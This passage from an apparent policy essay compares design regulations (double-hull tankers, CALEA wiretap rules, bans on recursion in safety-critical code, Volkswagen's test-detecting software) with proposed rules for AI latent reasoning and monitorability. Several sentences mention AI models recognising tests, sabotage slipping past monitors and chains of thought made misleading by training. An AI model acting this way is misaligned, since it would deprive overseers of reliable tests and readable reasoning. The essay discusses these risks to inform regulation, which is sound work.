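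The American rule leaves almost no room for other designs. A vessel of less than 5,000 gross tons can use a different containment system if the government finds it "as effective as a double hull". Larger ships can't, even though they carry the most oil. Congress had doubts about this from the start. The section of the Act that requires double hulls, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), also ordered a study of whether other designs could protect the sea equally well. In 2004, Congress ordered the Coast Guard to publish an index for comparing alternatives with double hulls, but it didn't let large ships use the index to qualify.

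The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted its own double-hull requirement in 1992 but accepts other designs that protect at least as well in collisions and groundings. One is the mid-deck tanker, which has double sides and a horizontal deck through the middle of its cargo tanks. The deck keeps the oil pressure at the bottom of the ship below the pressure of the sea outside, so if rocks tear the bottom open, water mostly flows in and keeps the oil inside.

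The IMO's 1995 guidelines for judging other designs compare each one with a reference double-hulled ship, using the formula

*E* = 0.5 × (*P* / *P*ᵣ) + 0.4 × (0.01 + *M*ᵣ) / (0.01 + *M*) + 0.1 × (0.025 + *X*ᵣ) / (0.025 + *X*),

where *P* is the probability that an accident spills nothing, *M* is the average share of the cargo spilled, and *X* is the average share spilled in the worst tenth of accidents. The small *r* marks the reference ship. A design passes if *E* is at least 1.

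Suppose the reference ship spills nothing in 80% of accidents, and its spills average 1.5% of its cargo across all accidents and 10% in the worst tenth. A new design spills nothing in only 60% of accidents, but its average is 0.9% and its worst-tenth figure is 5%. Its score is 0.375 + 0.526 + 0.167 = 1.07, so it passes, although it spills oil in twice as many accidents. If its average spill were 1.2%, it would score just under 1 and fail. The result depends on the weights, and choosing them means deciding how many small spills are as bad as one large one.

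A similar index could compare a latent-reasoning model with a conventional one, perhaps by combining how often a monitor misses sabotage, how serious the missed cases are, and how much investigators can reconstruct afterwards. But the IMO could base its calculations on records of where ships had been hit and how deep the damage went, whereas few serious AI accidents are on record. An AI model, unlike a hull, may also behave differently when it is being tested.

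The IMO approved a Swedish design, the Coulombi Egg, as an alternative in 1997, but the Coast Guard does not accept it for American waters. A shipowner who built one would therefore lose access to a huge market. Similarly, if one large market banned latent reasoning while another allowed equivalent designs, a developer might have to build two models or follow the stricter rule everywhere. The developer could still use the forbidden model internally in the second market, which a shipowner could not easily do with a tanker.

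### Telephony

By the early 1990s, digital switches, mobile phones and features such as call forwarding were making wiretaps harder. An informal FBI survey in 1993 found 91 cases in which technology had hindered an authorised tap. Congress responded in 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, or CALEA. It requires telephone companies to be able to isolate a customer's calls and deliver them to the government when a court authorises it, along with information such as the numbers dialled.

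CALEA does not specify how a switch must work, and it bars law enforcement agencies from requiring "any specific design of equipment" or prohibiting any equipment, service or feature. Applied to AI, the same approach would require every advanced model to be open to monitoring and forbid an agency to outlaw loops. A company can satisfy CALEA by following a public technical standard written by its industry. If someone considers the standard inadequate, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can set another.

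The telephone industry adopted a wiretapping standard in 1997, and the FBI objected that it lacked nine capabilities, such as the ability to keep listening to a conference call after the suspect had put it on hold. The FCC added six of them in 1999, a court sent four of those back in 2000, and the FCC restored them in 2002. The law had left the design open, but it took eight years from its passage to settle what the design had to achieve. An AI law that required "adequate monitorability" would invite the same dispute, with developers writing the first standard.

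The law's effect is hard to measure, because courts and police don't publish a list of the taps that would have failed without it. Congress authorised $500 million to modify older equipment. Companies could own compliant equipment for years without anyone being able to use its wiretapping feature, because the software also had to be activated. A decade after the law passed, the Justice Department's inspector general reported FBI estimates that companies had activated the required software on most newer wireless equipment but on only 10% to 20% of landline switches.

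CALEA doesn't require a telephone company to decrypt a message unless the company supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. The government can therefore receive a complete copy of a call and understand none of it. A law that gave overseers access to a model's chain of thought would have the same weakness if training had made the text misleading or obscure.

Built-in access can also help intruders. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) describes how unknown attackers tapped about 100 mobile phones in Greece in 2004 and 2005, including the prime minister's. The attackers secretly activated lawful-interception software that was already in the phone company's switches, although the company had not bought the system for managing it. CALEA did not apply in Greece, but manufacturers had developed such features to meet similar legal requirements in many countries.

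In 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several telecommunications companies and copied information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests. Critics of CALEA blamed the law for creating a valuable target, but that is only part of the explanation, since the hackers also stole large amounts of ordinary call records, which companies would have kept without the law. In January 2025, the FCC ruled that CALEA already required companies to secure their networks against such intrusions, but withdrew the ruling that November.

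A depth cap would not create an access point of this kind, because it only requires long reasoning to pass through text. The security risk arises when a developer or regulator stores that text. A central archive of every leading model's raw reasoning would be an attractive target for attackers, and legislators who required one would need to regulate its security at the same time.

### Safety-critical software

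A program consists of functions, which can call other functions to do part of their work. In recursion, a function calls itself, directly or through others. Programmers like recursion because it can express complicated tasks in a few lines. But each unfinished call takes up memory, and a program that runs out may crash or overwrite other data. This is a nuisance on a laptop, but a car's engine controller may have only a few thousand bytes for these calls and no one to restart it.

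MISRA C, a set of guidelines that the British motor industry first published in 1998, forbids functions from calling themselves, directly or indirectly. Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory included the same ban in *The Power of 10* (2006), a list of ten rules for safety-critical code. Another of its rules requires every loop to have a fixed upper limit that a checking tool can prove. Code breaks this rule if the tool can't prove the limit, even if the loop would always stop in time.

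The ban lets engineers calculate the most memory a program can need. Suppose the main function needs 100 bytes and calls function A, which needs 200 and calls function B, which needs 300. The program can need at most 100 + 200 + 300 = 600 bytes, the sum along its longest chain of calls. If the controller has 1,000 bytes available, the program can't run out. But if B can call itself, a second call to B raises the total to 900 bytes, and a third raises it to 1,200. An engineer may not be able to predict whether the program will fail, because that depends on its input.

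Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method for bounding opaque serial depth works in much the same way, by adding up steps along the longest path between readable points. If a model carries a state from token to token, that total keeps growing for as long as the model runs, which is the same problem recursion causes for the memory calculation. Looping a model's layers a fixed number of times is more like a loop with a proven limit, which Holzmann's rules allow. A legislator who copied those rules would allow fixed loops and forbid carried states unless the developer fixed the number of steps in advance.

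Tools can find most recursion by tracing which functions call which. This is harder when a program stores the addresses of functions and chooses which one to call while running. Holzmann bans that technique too, because it often prevents tools from proving that a program has no recursion. AI regulators would face a similar problem with internal states whose meaning is in doubt, and might also have to treat a state as unreadable unless the developer proved it readable.

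MISRA allows justified exceptions. A team can deviate from the recursion rule if it documents the reason and shows how it has dealt with the risk, for example by proving that a function never calls itself more than ten times. This exception is easy to judge because the proof establishes exactly what the ban was meant to ensure.

Neither standard is a law. Companies follow them because customers or broader safety standards call for it, and a court may ask whether they did. In a 2013 trial over a fatal crash in Oklahoma, Michael Barr, an expert for the plaintiffs, testified that Toyota had estimated its engine software would use 41% of the memory set aside for function calls. Barr put the figure at 94%, not counting the recursion he also found. The jury held Toyota liable. The case shows how recursion can make an engineer's safety margin unreliable, but it doesn't prove that recursion caused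 the crash, because an earlier NASA investigation had not found an electronic cause for reports of sudden acceleration in Toyotas.

There is little evidence that following such standards reduces errors overall. In *Assessing the value of coding standards* (2008), Boogerd and Moonen compared violations of the 2004 version of MISRA C with known faults in a piece of commercial television software. Violations predicted the location of faults better than chance for only 12 of the 72 rules that programmers had broken. They warned that fixing harmless violations could make software worse, since any change might introduce a new fault. Holzmann objected that programmers tend to ignore long rulebooks, so he stopped at ten rules that tools could mostly check.

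The recursion ban is meant to make a proof possible, and it does that whether or not recursive programs contain more mistakes, so these findings don't weaken the case for it much. A depth cap would be harder to justify, as Geoffrey Irving's remark about "a fake bound" suggests, because nobody can tell from the number of silent steps whether a model can plan something harmful within them. The size of the chip sets a natural limit on memory, but a legislator would have to choose the depth at which silent reasoning becomes dangerous.

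Banning recursion mostly takes away convenience, because a programmer can always replace it with a loop that does the same job, usually with some extra effort. Holzmann compared the rules to a seat belt, which feels uncomfortable at first and soon becomes a habit. An AI developer that gave up a carried state, however, might lose an ability that extra work could not restore.

Replacing recursion with a loop can also hide the original problem. Some programmers have the loop keep its own list of unfinished tasks, which can fill up just as the memory for function calls could. Holzmann's rules guard against this by also requiring fixed limits on loops and memory. A depth cap likewise needs its rule about what counts as readable, because otherwise a developer could meet the cap without fixing the problem it was meant to prevent.

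### When design rules have worked

Coglianese and Lazer argue in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that design rules tend to work best when companies are similar enough for one solution to fit most of them and the regulator knows that solution. Performance rules tend to work best when the regulator can measure results cheaply and reliably. If neither is true, they suggest making each company analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it. California's requirement that developers publish and obey their own safety frameworks is a rule of this kind.

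Leading AI developers still build fairly similar models, nearly all of them transformers. That makes a common design rule more practical now than it will be if architectures diverge. But naval architects knew what a second hull would do, whereas regulators don't know which AI design would solve the problem.

| Design rule | How well people understood the link to harm | How inspectors check it | Whether other designs can qualify |
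|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor feedback | Very well, from physics | Calculations and start-up tests | Yes, with a case-by-case justification |
| Double hulls | Well, from accident records | Plans and measurements | Small vessels only in the US; any size under IMO rules |
| Ban on recursion | Completely, for memory use | Automatic tools | Yes, with a documented reason |
| Cap on a model's silent depth | Partly; training also matters | Code, training records and run-time settings | Still to be decided |

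The link is much less certain for AI, as the mixed results from adding loops to Ouro showed. If a second hull helped in three kinds of collision and made little difference in five others, a naval architect would still have some reason to recommend it, but would want to know which kinds were most common.

Performance rules have also failed. In the early 1990s, New Zealand replaced much of its prescriptive building code with requirements for what a building should achieve, such as keeping water out. Builders then adopted untreated timber and new types of cladding, and tens of thousands of homes leaked and rotted. A 2009 estimate put the cost at about NZ$11 billion. Peter May, in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), attributes much of the failure to weak accountability. Officials had approved buildings without good evidence that they would meet the standard, and the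 damage took years to appear.

Emissions tests on Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer parallel to AI tests. Emissions rules set limits and left engineers free to decide how to meet them. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the standard test and turned the pollution controls up, then turned them down on the road. There, some cars sold in America emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software before investigators exposed it in 2015. Some AI models have also learned to recognise tests, though nobody intended them to.

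American law already banned software that detects tests, but the ban would not have been enough on its own, since investigators found the fraud by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. The ban on a design feature, the limit on emissions and the tests outside the laboratory were stronger together than any one of them was alone. This supports the hybrid approach to AI, provided that some of the testing takes place on models doing their normal work.

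*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a 2018 report by the National Academies, which advise the US government, warns against treating the choice as a contest between two types of rule. The report points out that catastrophes are too rare for regulators to rely on counting them, so regulators have to target something earlier in the chain of events. That can be a component, a test result for that component, or how a company manages its risks as a whole. A cap on silent depth and a test of monitorability both apply to earlier links in the chain, so the case for either depends on the evidence connecting that link to the harm.

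That evidence could improve quickly, so the exception clause is particularly important for AI. The double-hull law had no such clause, so large ships could not use the alternatives that Congress kept commissioning studies of. Chernobyl shows the opposite danger, because nobody independent had to approve the exception. In 1993 the NRC's advisers suggested a workable middle course, in which the applicant bears the burden of proof and the regulator says beforehand what proof would be enough.

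For a latent-reasoning model, the regulator could name a conventional model as the reference, much as the IMO does with double-hulled ships, and require the new model to be at least as easy to monitor. The developer would have to test it under the conditions most likely to expose a difference, including long tasks, unfamiliar kinds of sabotage and the highest loop setting anyone would use. Testing only on short tasks would be a mistake similar to that of the Soviet designers, who had data only for a reactor running above half power.

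An approval would also need to lapse when the developer changed the model's architecture or training. A well-maintained second hull protects a ship throughout its life, but further training could remove the property for which the regulator had approved a model's design.
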